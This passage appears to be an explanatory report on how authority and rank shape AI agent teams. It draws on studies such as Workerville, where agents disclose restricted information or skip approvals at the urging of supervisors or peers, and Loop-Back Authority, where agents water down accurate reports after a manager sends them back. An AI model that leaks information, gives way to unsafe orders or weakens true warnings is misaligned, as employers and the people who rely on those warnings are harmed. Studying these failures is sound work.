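Fukui had first tried the second task with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, in three pilot rounds. Teams found at least one error in eight of nine runs in the first round, five of eight in the second and one of nine in the third. Fukui suggests that the conversation among the agents drew Llama's attention away from the text, and says the model can review code when it works alone. Nobody tested this explanation. If conversation were the whole problem, the first round should have suffered too, because those agents also worked in teams. Chance would rarely produce so large a fall, so something in the set-up or the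 scoring may have changed between rounds. The fall is not evidence about rank without a breakdown by type of leadership.

### Unsafe requests from a supervisor

An AI worker faces a different test when the person giving it the task is also the source of the danger. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 210 workplace tasks, each with an opportunity to do something unsafe, under 16 sets of working conditions. The conditions differed in whether the supervisor's messages, the other agents' messages and the worker's long-term memory were each helpful, neutral or adverse. AI judges, whose accuracy people had checked, decided whether the worker had disclosed restricted information, damaged something or done the job badly.

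Workers disclosed information without authorisation 16.5 per cent of the time when none of the three influences (supervisor, colleagues and memory) was adverse, 60.1 per cent when two were, and 50.3 per cent when all three were. The rate may have been lower with three than with two because the full combination starts to resemble the attacks that developers train models to recognise. The comparison is also uneven, because three sets of conditions combined two adverse influences and only one combined all three.

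These figures show that working conditions affect how safely the models behave, but they do not isolate the effect of status. The adverse supervisor was in a hurry and asked the worker to skip approvals, reveal restricted material or carry out risky operations. A worker that complied may have been following an instruction, and might have done the same for anyone entitled to give one. The adverse colleagues also encouraged unsafe shortcuts, and the adverse memory contained resentment, conspiracy theories or examples of acting first and checking later. To isolate the effect of status, researchers would have to keep the request identical and change only the sender, for example from an intern to a chief executive.

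Luo and colleagues frame their results using research on how people behave at work. They report that the agents reacted to abusive supervisors and badly behaved colleagues much as that research predicts, but add that the mechanisms differ. A person who leaks documents after months of bad treatment may want revenge, whereas an agent that has just read a description of bad treatment may be continuing the story as such stories usually go.

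Workerville also measures safe conduct, which is only part of escalation. A worker that refuses a supervisor's request to send a confidential file prevents one disclosure, but if it doesn't tell anyone about the request, the supervisor can try again with another worker.

### A manager who sends the work back

When a human superior rejects a report, the writer may tone it down to avoid trouble. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, examined what AI writers do in a similar position. Teams of five agents wrote business reports about 43 laptops, using product details and customer reviews. For each laptop, one team's manager could only comment, while the other's could reject an agent's work and make it try again, up to twice per report. The same models filled the same roles in both teams.

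Reports from teams with the more powerful manager contained 53 per cent more hedging words, such as "may", "could" and "possible", than the other teams' reports, though they were no longer. Their first drafts were no more hesitant than the other teams' reports, and the extra hedging appeared after the manager sent the work back. The typical revised draft kept 88 per cent of the previous one and added qualifications to it.

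The agents faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, so fear of punishment cannot explain the change. Agachan and colleagues interpret it as a learned tendency to comply with criticism from an authority.

Extra hedging could weaken a warning in a safety report, as it did in Rockwell's statement about the ice on Challenger's launch tower. An AI reviewer might write in its first draft that a seal will fail below a certain temperature, and in its second that cold could possibly affect the seal. An engineer who receives only the second draft would not know how strong the evidence was. Segarra's manager asked her to save the word "definitely" for views that everyone shared, but an AI reviewer may soften its wording without being asked.

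The experiment dealt with laptop reports, which contained no safety warnings, and the word count cannot distinguish evasion from honest uncertainty. A good editor would also ask for more qualifications if a first draft were too confident. No team had an equal who could require a revision, so the experiment cannot show whether the writers hedged because a manager had told them to revise or because they tend to hedge whenever they revise. The two managers also differed in information as well as power, since the powerful one could read everything the team had written and the other read only the latest contribution.

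Both kinds of team were almost perfect on facts that anyone could check, such as the amount of memory in a laptop. Agachan and colleagues recommend that a failed check, rather than a manager's opinion of the quality, should trigger a revision. A reviewer could then be made to fix a wrong temperature without being made to soften a correct warning.

### Three copies of the same reviewer

Running another copy of a model costs little, so a company may add more reviewers to make up for one reviewer's mistakes. How well this works depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes.

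Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer misses 40 per cent of faults. If three reviewers err independently, the chance that all of them miss a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. If they are copies that share one bias, they may all miss nearly the same 40 per cent. With a shared bias towards senior authors, every copy would miss the faults in a vice-president's work, and ten copies would catch no more of them than three.

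Real copies would probably share some mistakes but not all, since a model's output varies from one run to the next. Suppose that 30 per cent of all faults fall in a blind spot that every copy shares, and that each copy misses one in seven of the remaining faults at random. Each copy then misses 40 per cent of all faults. All three miss the same 30 per cent in the blind spot, plus about 0.2 per cent by chance. The second and third copies therefore catch most of the faults that the first missed at random, but none of those in the blind spot.

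The shared bias also misleads the person who reads the results. Suppose one design in ten has a dangerous fault and reviewers never raise false alarms. After one reviewer passes a design, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. After three independent reviewers pass it, the chance is about 0.7 per cent. If the three are copies with exactly the same blind spot, the chance is still about 4 per cent, but the manager has three clean reports and may feel much safer.

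In Huang and colleagues' clinical team, the auditor and the last agent both acted after the senior clinician and could have restored the correct plan. Neither did so in any run that included the remark about experience. But the last agent could see the auditor's choice, so it may have followed the auditor rather than made the same mistake independently.

In another of their experiments, a decision-making agent counted opinions without considering where they came from. Seven analyst agents had read customers' complaints about a phone and blamed the hardware. Three engineer agents had diagnostic records that pointed to the true cause, a software fault. The decision-making agent began on the engineers' side but ended on the analysts' side in all four runs, and the analysts did not need a title to persuade it. Because the analysts relied on the same kind of evidence, their seven opinions deserved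 much less weight than seven separate investigations would have.

Using models from several companies should help, but these may share biases because developers use overlapping text and similar training methods. Agachan and colleagues had five models from different developers judge the laptop reports. All five, on average, rated the reports from the teams with the weaker manager as more useful. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports, and one preferred the weaker manager's team in 14 of 20 pairs while the other did in 7 of 19. The AI judges may have detected a small difference that people miss, or they may share a bias against hedging. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that their judges could have the same preferences, and 20 pairs are too few to show which explanation is right.

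A company can measure how much its reviewers' errors overlap by planting faults and recording which ones they all miss. It can also withhold the author's name from one reviewer. That reviewer would lose some useful information, since an experienced engineer's designs probably contain fewer mistakes, but at least one check would not depend on the engineer's reputation.

### When a machine raises the alarm

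An automated reviewer usually cannot stop a launch by itself. Someone has to read its warning, believe it and take it to a person with authority. Suppose a reviewer detects 95 per cent of dangerous faults, but each warning must then pass through three members of staff, who each forward 80 per cent of the warnings they should. The person who can act would hear about only about 49 per cent of the faults. Improving the reviewer's detection rate to 100 per cent would raise that to 51 per cent. Removing two of the three steps would raise it to 76 per cent without changing the reviewer.

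People can trust such a system too much as well as too little. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied too heavily on systems presented as authoritative, or misjudged how far to trust a system after seeing it make small mistakes. In those cases the machine has the status. If a company introduces its reviewer as an expert, staff may stop checking designs the reviewer has passed. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that hiding the authority label, or prompting people to think before they accept a recommendation, reduces this effect.

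A warning from a machine can also conflict with an order from a person. In July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Seconds later their automatic collision warning system signalled them to climb, but they kept descending. The cargo aircraft was also descending, because its own system had signalled its crew to descend. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

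The controller's formal authority may have influenced the crew, but the rules of the time were also unclear about which instruction had priority. The crew had to choose within seconds and could not know that the controller had overlooked the conflict with the other aircraft's warning system. International rules now require pilots to follow the automatic warning, so they no longer have to decide whether to defer to the controller or the machine.

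Following every warning is practical only when false alarms are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 designs, of which ten are dangerous. It flags nine of the dangerous designs and 5 per cent of the safe ones. The engineers receive about 59 warnings, about 50 of them false. An engineer who investigates ten warnings will probably find only one or two real problems. If she then starts to skip warnings, she is responding sensibly to her experience, and training her to respect the machine will not help much. A scoring method like Fukui's, which registered something in every clean document, would be useless as an alarm.

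Rank can still affect what an engineer does with an automated reviewer's warning, even when she believes it. Criticising a vice-president's design carries no risk for the system, but she may risk a good deal by taking the criticism to him. The system may make that conversation easier, though, because she can present the problem as something it found and ask him how to answer it. He can then disagree without calling her incompetent. But he can also dismiss a machine's warning without the awkwardness of dismissing a colleague's, and ignore it without offending anyone.

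OpenAI credits an automatic alarm for its 48-hour warning to the New South Wales government, an example of a machine's warning leading to action. But OpenAI had also changed its rule about when to notify people, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the alarm.
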